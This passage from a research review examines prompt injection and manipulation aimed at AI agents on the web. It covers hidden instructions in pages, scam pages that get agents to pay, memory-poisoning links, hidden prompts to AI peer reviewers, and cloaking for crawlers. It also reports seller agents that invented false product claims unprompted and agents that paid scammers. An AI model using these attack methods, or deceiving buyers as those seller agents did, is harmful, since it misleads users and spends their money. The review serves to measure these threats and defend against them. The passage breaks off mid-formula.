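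Both searches missed most social media, anything behind a login, and instructions worded in unfamiliar ways. Khodayari and colleagues' method also missed instructions inside images and many that weren't in English.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used data from the company's own monitoring instead. Monitoring can catch live attacks that an archive has not stored, but the sample depends on what the company monitors. Visible text made up 37.8% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data, while Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236 of their 15,387 instances (1.5%) were visible. Much of the difference probably comes from the headers, which made up half of Khodayari and colleagues' sample.

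### What the instructions are for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted their instances by apparent aim. An instance could have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total. A host is roughly a separate website or server.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Telling it to produce random numbers or nonsense |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Forbidding reuse of the page |
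| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 | Asking for a particular word in the reply |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 | Asking for praise or citations |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Asking for confidential text |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Replacing the task with another one |

Most of the disruption was probably defensive, although the researchers classed it as offensive. The study covered 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must have had both instructions meant to disrupt AI readers and instructions meant to protect material. Many site owners were apparently trying to make their pages useless to AI crawlers. One phrasing, which tells an AI to repeat a fixed string forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, about half of the total. The archive contributed only 285 hosts, so the targeted searches must have found most of these copies.

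Pranks are common too. Google found many invisible instructions to change the AI's tone, and Unit 42 reported a site with an instruction for any AI to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Some instructions are helpful. Google found requests for AI systems to include relevant context in their summaries, and Unit 42's report begins with a notice that AI agents should treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

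In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of instructions were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 6.2% to trigger unauthorised payments. Unit 42 rates severity by what the author intended, so it calls a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database "critical", even though few agents reading a web page would have a database to delete. Google thought a similar command to erase a user's files was unlikely to succeed.

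### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions, each on its original page, by asking 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

Models complied most often when they read the page as plain text, which loses the clues that a sentence was hidden. They complied in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with HTML or a structured snapshot, and 0.2% with the server's full response. The 8% in the study's abstract is the rate for small models reading plain text (24 of 300 trials). The other groups of models complied in 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text trials.

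Part of the apparent protection from structure came from failed trials. HTML pages and full responses were often too long for a model to process, and 20% and 26% of those trials, respectively, ended in an error. Excluding these errors raises the compliance rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so structure still seems to help.

In six trials, the model warned about the instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

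These rates could understate how often a determined attacker would succeed. Plain text and HTML leave out the server's headers, so in some trials the model probably never received the instruction. Many of the instructions were also crude, and they usually told the model to abandon the summary it was writing. Wang and Saxena suggested that injected instructions did poorly against their trading agent because the instructions conflicted with its assigned task in a similar way.

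### Pages that try to make agents pay

In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks described 13 live examples of web pages with hidden instructions to AI readers. One page has instructions for an agent to buy running shoes, and another has instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. The most elaborate, a scam advertiser's page selling "military" glasses, contained 24 attempts to get an ad-screening AI to approve it, each hidden or encoded in a different way. The company knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad-screening system.

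Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* examined two campaigns and tested them on 26 models. The first is a website posing as documentation for a Python library. Its author stuffed the page with keywords so that it would appear in searches about installing the library. Text positioned off the screen says that a particular error means the developer needs a $3 licence key, and gives a payment link. The page repeats the offer in its structured data, which sites publish for search engines.

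Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in a closed environment without real money. Four of the 26 models (15%) made the payment: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is far above the rates for web instructions in general. One possible reason is that this text mixes an instruction with a false claim that paying is the next step, rather than asking the agent to abandon its task. A human developer could fall for the same claim, and the visible page asks human visitors to pay as well.

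The second campaign imitates DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text labels the fake site as the official one and contains instructions for AI systems to rank it first. When Zscaler included the real site in the model's input, no model was fooled. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when reading it alongside other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page.

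Zscaler describes these results as real-world impact, but the payments happened only in its own test. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received real money, but in larger amounts than the scam asks for, so that money may have come from something else. The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of pages linked to the fake library, so adding up the two companies' cases would count it twice.

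### Links that change an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants save facts about a user between conversations, such as a preference for short answers. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using this feature to promote themselves.

The method relies on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that some companies put beside articles on their websites. The button is a link that opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the article and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves the second instruction, it may favour the company months later, when the reader has forgotten the article and asks for a recommendation.

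The text arrives as if the user had typed it, unlike an instruction hidden in a page, so the model has little basis for treating it as untrustworthy. Users can see the full request by hovering over the button and reading the link, but few are likely to do so.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses. Some gave health or financial advice, and one was a security company. Free tools produce the links, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited by AI.

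The true number of companies is probably higher, because this count comes from email and the practice takes place mainly on websites. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked or how often an assistant saved the request. It said the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported earlier.

### Messages to AI reviewers in scientific papers

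Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, other researchers review it, and some of them now paste the manuscript into a chatbot. In July 2025, after a report by Nikkei Asia, *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 papers on the preprint server arXiv with instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. Most of the instructions were just to give a positive review or recommend acceptance. Three papers contained a detailed outline for the review, which listed the strengths to praise and limited the weaknesses to small, easily fixed points.

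Lin searched for known phrases and calls the count a lower bound. Authors can put an instruction in the version they submit for review and delete it before posting the paper publicly, so the search could find only instructions left in the public version.

One author defended the practice as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a neutral instruction, such as a request to review a different paper, would expose the reviewer just as well without helping the author. All 18 papers had instructions that favoured their own authors. Lin also notes that many of the instructions were nearly identical, so some authors may have copied them without much thought.

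These particular messages probably didn't achieve much. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one and found that the model still listed the paper's weaknesses, and that the review was positive with or without the message. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Purpose-built attacks work better. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99.

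Authors may not need hidden text to get higher scores from AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which software repeatedly rewrote a paper's presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments, without changing the scientific evidence. The attack succeeded 75.1% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Gaming a signal this way is much harder to forbid than injecting instructions, because authors are supposed to improve their writing.

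### When the organisers hide the message

The organisers of the machine learning conference ICML 2026 hid neutral instructions in papers to catch reviews written by AI. For each paper, software picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added hidden text to the PDF telling any AI to include both in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking a given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model that followed the instruction.

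The hidden instruction caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of these reviewers. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

That is ten times the highest rate in the web experiment, probably because adding two phrases to a review doesn't conflict with writing it, whereas most instructions on the web tell a model to abandon its task. The organisers could also test their wording in advance. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of instruction under the same conditions, so this explanation is only plausible. Still, the ICML result shows that the low rates on web pages don't mean good models can generally ignore hidden text.

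The 795 reviews are also the clearest evidence that hidden instructions work outside a laboratory. They don't show how many reviewers used AI, because a careful reviewer could have deleted the phrases or rewritten the text.

Traps like this can hurt innocent people. The NeurIPS conference used a similar one in 2026, and the computer scientist Sören Auer saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to a Word document. He initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors were cheating, and changed his mind only after finding the same kind of text in a second one, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). His suspicion was reasonable, since the rules of another conference, ICLR, already classed hidden instructions to AI as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

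### Hidden text in job applications

Job applications provide the best data on how many people try to influence an AI reader. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. They used software to find text that a program could extract but a person could not see, then used an LLM to judge whether the applicant had hidden it on purpose. This method flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

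In over 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text was a list of skills, invented experience or words from the job advertisement. Only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, had an instruction to the AI. The rest resemble keyword stuffing. About 0.6–0.8% of CVs already had hidden text between 2019 and 2023, when much of the screening was presumably simple keyword matching.

In the data that go back far enough, the share of CVs flagged for hidden text rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. The researchers suspect that it rose as applicants heard about the trick and fell as they became afraid of getting caught. The true figures may be slightly different, because a manual check suggested that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false alarms, such as leftover template text. The researchers measured how common hidden text was, how it changed, what it contained and who used it, but not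 whether it helped anyone get an interview.

### Pages that only AI crawlers receive

A site owner can influence AI readers without hiding text in the page that people see. The server can recognise an AI crawler and send it a different page, as search spammers did when they used cloaking to deceive Google. *A Whole New World* (2025) argues that AI agents have predictable fingerprints, which let a malicious site tell them apart from human visitors.

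In 2025 the security company SPLX set up a website for Zerphina Quortane, a fictional product designer. According to CyberScoop, people saw an ordinary professional biography, while AI crawlers received a version full of negative comments about her. That version relied on false claims rather than commands. To serve it, the site only had to check the name that a crawler sends with its request.

There is no good estimate of how common this is. Conductor, a search marketing company, says that some sellers of AI optimization now advise businesses to show bots different content from what people see, supposedly because LLMs struggle with complex websites. The bot version could contain the same facts in a simpler layout, or its content could be quite different.

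The web counts above can also miss cloaked instructions. Common Crawl wouldn't capture instructions that a site sends only to ChatGPT's crawler. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, 34% of the instructions embedded in page elements had disappeared. Most owners had probably changed or removed the content, but some sites may have been showing automated browsers a different version.

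### Do rare successes matter?

Data from the web suggest that injected instructions pose little risk to an agent browsing at random. If agents read a billion pages, about 8,000 would contain an injected instruction, at the rate found in Common Crawl. Agents would obey about 130 of these instructions at a 1.6% success rate, or about 650 at 8%. Many of those would be pranks or attempts to keep crawlers away. The average rate probably overstates agents' exposure, because the instructions were less common on the most popular sites.

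Khodayari and colleagues argue that low rates still matter because the instructions stay online for a long time and agents may read them repeatedly. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had stored a year earlier, two-thirds already contained an instruction. Their point about exposure is fair, but repeated reading doesn't make a harmless instruction dangerous.

Targeted attacks are a better reason for concern. An agent that searches for the fake Python library by name has a good chance of landing on its page, however rare such pages are across the web. Successful attacks are also concentrated in certain models, since an agent whose model paid the $3 once would probably pay again. Suppose 10,000 agents visit the page and 500 run on a model that pays. The attacker could receive 500 payments even if every other model refused.

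The harm from an obeyed instruction depends on what the agent is allowed to do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint says a browser assistant is low-risk if it can only summarise pages. All 5,200 trials by Khodayari and colleagues used this kind of assistant, so obeying an instruction spoiled a summary. In Zscaler's test, the agent that obeyed made a payment.

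## How do incentives change when AI agents are the main readers?

Most people who publish adversarial content do it for money, so the amount should depend on how well it pays. AI agents change how well it pays because they read quickly, cost little to run and can sometimes buy what they read about. They also affect honest publishers, whose readers increasingly get an answer without visiting the page.

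### How much of the audience is automated?

By some counts, programs already make most requests for web pages. Cloudflare, which sells website security and tools for blocking crawlers, put the bots' share at 57.5% in June 2026. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a figure of 53% from the security company Thales's 2026 report. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* also uses Cloudflare's data but gives only 35.49% for the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all web requests, including the many images and scripts that a person's browser fetches with each page. A crawler may take only the text, which probably explains much of the gap.

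Most of these bots aren't AI agents. Rynne Whitnah, a technical lead at IBM, said on a company podcast that scrapers and search engine crawlers have long outnumbered people online. 51Degrees, which sells device-detection software, attributes 13% of web traffic to AI bots (Benjamin, 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*). TollBit, which sells paywalls for bots, counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in 50 two quarters earlier, according to Digiday. Most AI bots only collect text. Training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, according to the annual report of HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection.

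Agents that click links, fill in forms and buy things are a smaller group but growing fast. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that HUMAN recorded 2.6 times as many agent requests in October 2026 as in September, and about eight times as many as in August. Much of the growth came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, another seller of bot protection, measured a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic for the third quarter. The periods and definitions differ, so the two growth rates aren't directly comparable.

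All of these companies except IBM and TechnologyChecker sell ways to detect, block or charge bots, so they benefit when website owners worry about bots. Every company in the group also sees only part of the web. Their counts could even be too low, because some agents imitate human visitors well enough to escape detection. The growth is probably real, since companies with different data all report it, but the exact shares are uncertain.

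### Clicks lost to AI answers

The best evidence on lost clicks comes from researchers with no commercial interest in the result. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited over 1,000 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear on many search pages. Over two weeks, the appearance of a summary reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches with no clicks by 34.5%. Clicks on adverts didn't change, and people who saw the summaries didn't find their searches any better.

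Links inside the summaries supplied only about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which followed 900 US adults for a month, found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to an AI Overview. Exploratory results in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) suggest that visits to publishers' sites may fall further as people move to Google's conversational AI Mode.

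As many as 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. This widely quoted figure comes from SparkToro, a marketing research company that used data from Similarweb, which sells traffic statistics. AI answers can't explain all of it, because it includes searches that never needed a click, such as a quick check of the weather.

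When people read AI answers instead of visiting websites, newspapers lose advertising revenue and search spammers lose affiliate commissions. A kettle maker loses less, because it can still profit if an AI answer recommends its kettle and the shopper never opens its website. AI answers therefore make attracting visits less profitable, whether it's done honestly or dishonestly, and make influencing the recommendations more important.

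### What a writer can expect to gain

A writer's expected gain from a piece of adversarial content is roughly

G = n × p × v − c − q × F

Here n is the number of readers the text reaches, p is the chance of fooling each one, and v is the value of each success. The cost of producing and publishing the text is c, the probability that the writer gets caught is q, and the penalty if caught is F.

Agents probably increase n for sellers. In HUMAN's October data, 85% of agent requests went to product pages and search pages, where sellers have the most to gain from changing the text. But a page can affect an agent only if the agent retrieves it, and many of the planted pages in the earlier experiments were never retrieved.

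Having agents as readers could raise or lower p. Success rates in the experiments described so far range from 1.6% for injected instructions found on the web to 100% for the best false news stories against one trading agent. Writers do gain one clear advantage, because they can test a draft on a model quickly and privately. Testing a false advert on people takes longer and risks a complaint.

Manipulating an agent successfully is worth more if the agent can buy things itself. HUMAN found that 1.9% of agent requests in October reached a checkout page. Microsoft's analytics tool Clarity found a checkout in 25% of agent sessions, compared with 15% of human ones (Rijo, 2026, *Checkout appears in 25% of AI agent sessions vs 15% for humans*). The two agent figures may be consistent, because the first counts requests and the second counts sessions. An agent that opens 49 product pages and then one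 checkout page in a single session has reached checkout in 2% of its requests but 100% of its sessions. It's unclear whether the agent or its user pressed the button in the Clarity sessions.

The research firm PitchBook estimates that agents so far handle only about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work that people could plausibly give them. Its analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov that agents can't participate fully in the online economy until companies solve the problems of payments and liability.

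The evidence on production costs is much clearer than the evidence on expected penalties. Wang and Saxena describe fabricated content as "essentially free to produce at scale", and Li and colleagues say that automated tools keep reducing the cost of rewriting pages for AI search engines. The expected penalty may be lower when agents are the readers, because a shopper who never saw the misleading text won't know what to complain about. A rewrite that keeps every fact and changes only the presentation may not break any rule.

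Cheap text matters most for obscure subjects. Suppose a publisher gains $10 each time an article fools a reader, and the article fools 1% of its readers. Each reader is then worth 10 cents on average. An article bought from a freelancer for $50 needs 500 readers to break even, while one that a model writes for 10 cents needs only one. The publisher can therefore target questions that hardly anybody asks, which often have the fewest competing pages. But if the expected penalty is $20 per article, even the 10-cent article needs 201 readers. When text is almost free, the expected penalty is nearly the whole cost and the main remaining deterrent.

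### What influences a buying agent?

Several experiments have measured how agents respond to sellers' text. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to isolate their effects on agents' choices. All the models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. They avoided products labelled "sponsored" and favoured endorsed ones. When another model made small changes to a product's description to suit the buying agents, it could gain a substantial share of sales.

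*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents exchanged messages with agents for competing businesses. Customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable as offering better quality. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 withstood attempts to manipulate them, while those running on GPT-4o sent all their payments to the manipulating business when it used the strongest injected instructions.

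*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measures how much a persuasive sentence is worth in money, which neither of the studies above does. The researchers gave a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of them, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. That increase is the sentence's "price-equivalent". They also swapped the order of the products to balance out any effect of position.

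The main dataset had 113,472 trials on seven models. Six kinds of cue each won at least 95% of the choices at equal prices, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Some of the influence came from presentation alone. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" earned one of the largest premiums over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two sentences give the same facts.

Suppose 1,000 agents are choosing between two identical $100 headphones, and half buy from each seller. One seller could add the strongest of these cues, charge $121.40, and still get half the sales, bringing in an extra $10,700. Preferring a popular product isn't irrational if the claim that it's popular is true. But a false claim is just as easy to write, and the models in this test couldn't check it.

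Real shops have more than two products, and some of the models were fairly old, including GPT-4o. The price-equivalent also applies only when the rival product has no such sentence. If both products are described as bestsellers, the advantage presumably shrinks or disappears.

### When writers respond to the rule

Hardt and colleagues (2016) studied this kind of problem in *Strategic Classification*. Their model is a game with two moves. First, somebody publishes a rule for classifying people or documents. Then everyone subject to the rule decides whether to change their features in order to get a better result. A writer with features x will change them to y if

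f(y) − c(x, y) > f(x)

where f is the value of the rule's decision to the writer and c is the cost of the change.

Suppose a search engine scores plumbers' pages from 0 to 100 and recommends those with at least 50, because good plumbers usually score that high. A recommendation is worth $200, and each extra point costs $20, so plumbers who score between 40 and 50 will pay to reach 50. The engine can raise the threshold to 60, which is too expensive to reach for plumbers who started below 50. But this defence also means that honest, good plumbers with scores in the fifties have to pay for extra points to stay recommended.

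If an LLM cuts the cost to $1 a point, a plumber would pay for up to 200 extra points to get a recommendation, so no threshold on a 100-point scale will keep bad plumbers out. Signals that worked because good writing was expensive become less useful, while those that are still hard to fake, such as a link from a carefully run website, keep more of their value.

The model treats each writer separately, but writers compete for a few places in search results. In an experiment by Raifer and colleagues (2017), students wrote documents for a search engine and revised them after seeing each round's ranking. They tended to imitate the documents that had won. Kurland and Tennenholtz, who review this research in *Competitive Search* (2022), argue that search engines should be designed with such reactions in mind.

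Always putting the most relevant page first can eventually make search results worse. Suppose 60% of people who search for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal. If the engine always ranks a page about cars first, every writer who wants the top place will write about cars. Sometimes ranking a page about the animal first gives writers a reason to write good ones.

### A prisoner's dilemma between two sellers

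Sellers who copy each other's attacks can all end up worse off. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested manipulative pages on AI search engines and found that each seller had a reason to attack, but recommendation rates fell for all products as the attacks spread. Buecheler and colleagues summarise this as similar to a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two sellers compete for 100 shoppers who ask an AI search engine what to buy, and each recommendation earns the seller $10 in profit. If both sellers are honest, the engine recommends each product 40 times and something else 20 times. A seller can spend $20 on text that praises its own product and criticises the other. If only one does this, it gets 60 recommendations and its rival gets 10. If both do, the engine finds criticism of both products and recommends each only 25 times.

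| | Seller B is honest | Seller B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A is honest | A: $400, B: $400 | A: $100, B: $580 |
| Seller A manipulates | A: $580, B: $100 | A: $230, B: $230 |

Seller A earns more by manipulating, whether seller B stays honest ($580 instead of $400) or also manipulates ($230 instead of $100). The same is true for seller B, so both manipulate and earn $230 each, although each would have earned $400 if both had stayed honest. The table doesn't include shoppers' losses.

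A large enough penalty can change this outcome. With an expected penalty above $180, each seller does better by staying honest whatever the other does. Between $130 and $180, a seller gains from manipulating only if the other is honest, so one of them will probably manipulate. Below $130, the dilemma remains. Two sellers who compete for years might learn to stay honest with no penalty, but this is much harder on the web, where a new seller can appear at any time.

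### Seller agents that exaggerate without being told to

Sellers may soon leave such decisions to agents of their own. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they do. The researchers took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store. Each is advertised as retrieving information such as a product's price or an account's follower count. The researchers first ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and checked which of 12 facts about each it returned. This gave them 360 questions per platform and a record of which tools could answer each one.

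A seller agent then managed each tool's description. In every round, it received the original description, a sample of the tool's real output, its competitors' descriptions and how many times buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instructed objective was to be selected more often in the next round, with no mention of honesty. The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone.

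Sellers running on all five models began to claim more facts, including some that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, most new claims at least matched the sample output, and buyers chose suitable tools about as often as before. Sellers running on the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, went much further. Their final Amazon descriptions contained an average of 4.7 claims that the sample output contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. (Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini.)

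The Gemini sellers also copied the wording of their most successful competitors, as Raifer's students had done. Eventually the descriptions were so similar that buyers often chose a tool by its position in the list. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than the 28% they would get by choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%, compared with 35% for random choice.

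This differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that the sellers as a group couldn't lose sales, because buyers had to choose a tool for every question. Buyers and the sellers of the best tools suffered most of the harm. The best tools lost at least ten percentage points of share in seven of the ten combinations of model and platform.

The experiment left out several things that limit exaggeration in real markets. Buyers saw no reviews, usage counts or company names, and started each question with no memory of tools that had failed them. Sellers faced no penalty for false claims. The result shows how quickly descriptions can lose their value without these checks. It also shows that deception can arise without anyone intending it, since the owners asked only for more sales.

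### A thousand identical readers

Many agents run on the same few models, so they are more likely to be fooled together, even if each agent is no easier to fool. Suppose 1,000 agents read a false claim and each has a 0.1 chance of believing it. If they make their mistakes independently, about 100 will be fooled, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If the agents are identical and receive the same input, the average is still 100, but there's a 90% chance that none is fooled and a 10% chance that all 1,000 are.

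Real agents are somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the standard deviation is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where n is the number of agents and p is each one's chance of being fooled.

| Correlation between failures (ρ) | Average number fooled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 212 |
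| 1 | 100 | 300 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation. This matters most when harm depends on many agents failing together, as in the simulated market where a false headline caused a crash only if enough agents sold at once.

A writer who publishes one untested text can expect the same average gain from identical readers as from independent ones. But a writer who can test drafts in private does much better against identical readers. If each draft has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 30 drafts works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The writer can publish only the successful draft and fool all 1,000 agents. If the agents' reactions were independent, a draft that fooled one of them would be no more likely to fool the others, so testing would be useless.

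The agents now reading the web are more alike than the number of users suggests. According to Rijo, four products from Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN detected in October, with 59% from Muse alone. But the leading products change quickly. In May, Perplexity's browser Comet sent 47% of agent traffic and OpenAI's Atlas sent 20.3%, according to PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing*. By October, Comet's share was 3.6%. Someone writing to exploit agents therefore has only a few products to test against at any time, but may have to start again within months.

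Two users of Muse can still get different results, because they ask different questions and their agents may open different pages. Concentration also helps with defence. If a company corrects a weakness in its agent, it protects everyone who uses that agent, while no single correction can reach all human shoppers.

### Blocking, charging and feeding crawlers junk

Many publishers would rather keep AI readers away, or at least be paid for their visits. The simplest method is robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit a website. In October 2026 Google and Bing said they would honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Google and Bing back one robots.txt rule*). But crawlers can ignore the file, and a site that opts out of training can still appear in AI answers if search engines retrieve its pages.

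Cloudflare can enforce a site owner's wishes by refusing a crawler's connection. Since mid-2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new domains. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare complain in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google uses one crawler for both search and AI. Publishers who blocked it would also disappear from Google's search engine, which by Cloudflare's count supplies about 88% of referral traffic.

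Most sites still seem to be open to bots. DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Some owners may let bots in deliberately, since a shop that blocks agents could lose customers. Others may not know which visitors are bots. Publishers have asked the US Congress to pass a bill requiring AI scrapers to identify themselves (Rijo, 2026, *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*).

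Charging for access works best for large publishers. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Their company profits from such deals, yet they say licensing is unlikely to replace all the revenue publishers have lost. TollBit sells bot paywalls and also helps owners make a separate version of their site for agents, according to the website for its *State of the Bots* (2026). Such versions can be honest, but as they become normal, it will be harder to spot cloaking just by checking whether a site treats bots differently.

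Some website owners feed junk to unwanted crawlers. In 2025 Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads crawlers that ignore a site's rules into a maze of AI-written pages. Cloudflare said the pages use real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. A free program called Nepenthes instead produces endless pages of nonsense. Both waste the crawler's time, and nonsense could also damage a model trained on it, though there is little public evidence that this has happened.

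These defences are reasonable for each publisher but could make AI readers easier to exploit. Suppose 100 pages discuss a product and ten of them are adversarial. If owners block AI readers from half of the honest pages and none of the adversarial ones, the adversarial share of the pages AI can read rises from 10% to 18% (10 of 55). Agarwal and Sen raise a similar concern, that AI answers may get worse if many good publishers withhold their work.

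### Could agents be harder to fool than people?

An agent can read fifty reviews in the time a person takes to read one, without getting tired. It could also compare every claim with the manufacturer's specifications and ignore "bestseller" badges. If most agents did this, false claims would be less likely to succeed, and sellers would gain more by publishing accurate details than by inventing praise.

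Some evidence supports this view. The agents in the mock shop avoided sponsored products. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each choice instead of text. It resisted most of their persuasive sentences, but not the strongest claims of popularity. In four of the five toolflation markets, buyers did about as well as before despite the exaggerated descriptions.

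Models can also respond to persuasion that works on people. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment with 126,000 conversations, in which classic techniques such as appeals to authority raised three models' compliance with requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. The experiment tested safety rules, not shopping, so it shows only that the techniques can work on models.

Agents may also make poor use of their ability to read widely. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. AI answers were less varied than ordinary results, and they cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. Newer systems may do better, but an AI search engine won't necessarily use the best sources just because it can reach them.

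Comparing sources helps most when they are independent. Suppose an agent consults five sources, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and believes the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But a seller who writes three of the five can decide the answer every time, and writing three pages now costs very little.

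## Which defences work, and what do the rules forbid?

The operator of an automated reader can refuse a source, examine its text, check its claims against other sources or limit what the program may do. If the program trades shares, the exchange can also halt trading. These defences stop different kinds of exploit, and most of them also block some honest content.

### Refusing sources

A program that never reads a page is safe from any false claim, gamed signal or injected instruction on it. TrustRank applied a similar idea to links. Zhang and colleagues had planted comments that got invented businesses into deep-research reports. They tested the crudest form of this defence by blocking eight sites where anyone can post, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and rerunning one agent on all 176 of their questions.

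The agent read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it didn't search for replacements. The quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But a language model gave the scores, and the researchers warn that they mostly reflect how well the agent writes. Losing a first-hand account of cancelling a Comcast contract, the sort of thing people read Reddit for, could easily leave the scores unchanged.

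A blocklist also misses hacked sites and any open site that isn't on it. The Chinese companies that sell placement in AI answers mostly use paid news sites and large portals, so blocking Reddit would hardly affect them.

### Judging the text

A finer filter checks every page and rejects only the suspicious ones. One old method uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It can catch garbled strings of characters, but planted comments are usually written in normal prose. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 comments containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones and found the planted ones slightly more fluent, so a perplexity filter would tend to discard honest comments and keep the adverts.

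They also considered asking an LLM to screen each page. This would increase model calls by 7–11% if it screened only user-written pages, and by 33–61% if it screened all pages. They didn't measure how well it would work. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* says that none of the defences stopped the attack without making the results worse, which is more than the study shows.

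Yu and colleagues did measure LLM screening, mainly on product listings. In their system, SCI-Defense, a model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion techniques: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads to a verdict. The listing's overall score is a weighted average of the five or, if it is higher,

b = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65)

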